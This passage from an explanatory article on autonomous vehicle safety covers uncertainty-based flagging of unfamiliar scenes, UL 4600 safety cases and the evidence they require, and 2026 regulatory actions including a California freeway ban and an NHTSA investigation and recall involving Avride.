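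This criterion fills a gap because an uncertainty score can be computed without a recording of what happened next, so it can flag a scene before anyone has labelled it hazardous. It might have flagged a case like the pickup in Phoenix. It is less likely to have flagged the speeding car in the right-turn lane, because the training data could include thousands of cars in such lanes and statistically justify a confident forecast. Low uncertainty is only weak evidence that a situation is familiar, so the criterion is better for choosing which scenes to investigate than for deciding that a system is safe.

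UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 sets a maximum miss rate.

A safety case might claim that the car avoids hitting pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. To support this claim, a company could show how early perception detects such people, how often the forecaster includes a crossing trajectory when using the car's own tracks, and whether the forecast probabilities are calibrated. It would also need simulated and real drives showing that the planner brakes in time. The miss rate would support only the forecasting step. An assessor could object that the tests used clean tracks or included nobody pushing a bicycle, and the company would have to provide more evidence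 or narrow its claim.

UL 4600 also expects companies to keep checking the safety argument after the cars are on the road. US regulators have relied heavily on evidence from public roads in 2026. Rivers reports that California's motor vehicle department justified its freeway ban by citing the repeated entries into construction zones, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes, and in May the agency opened an investigation into another developer, Avride, after 21 reported incidents. NHTSA's *PE26003 Open Resume* describes cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for vehicles ahead. Avride later filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). Errors in perception, forecasting or planning could each cause the behaviour NHTSA describes, and the agency did not need to establish which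 was responsible before opening its investigation.
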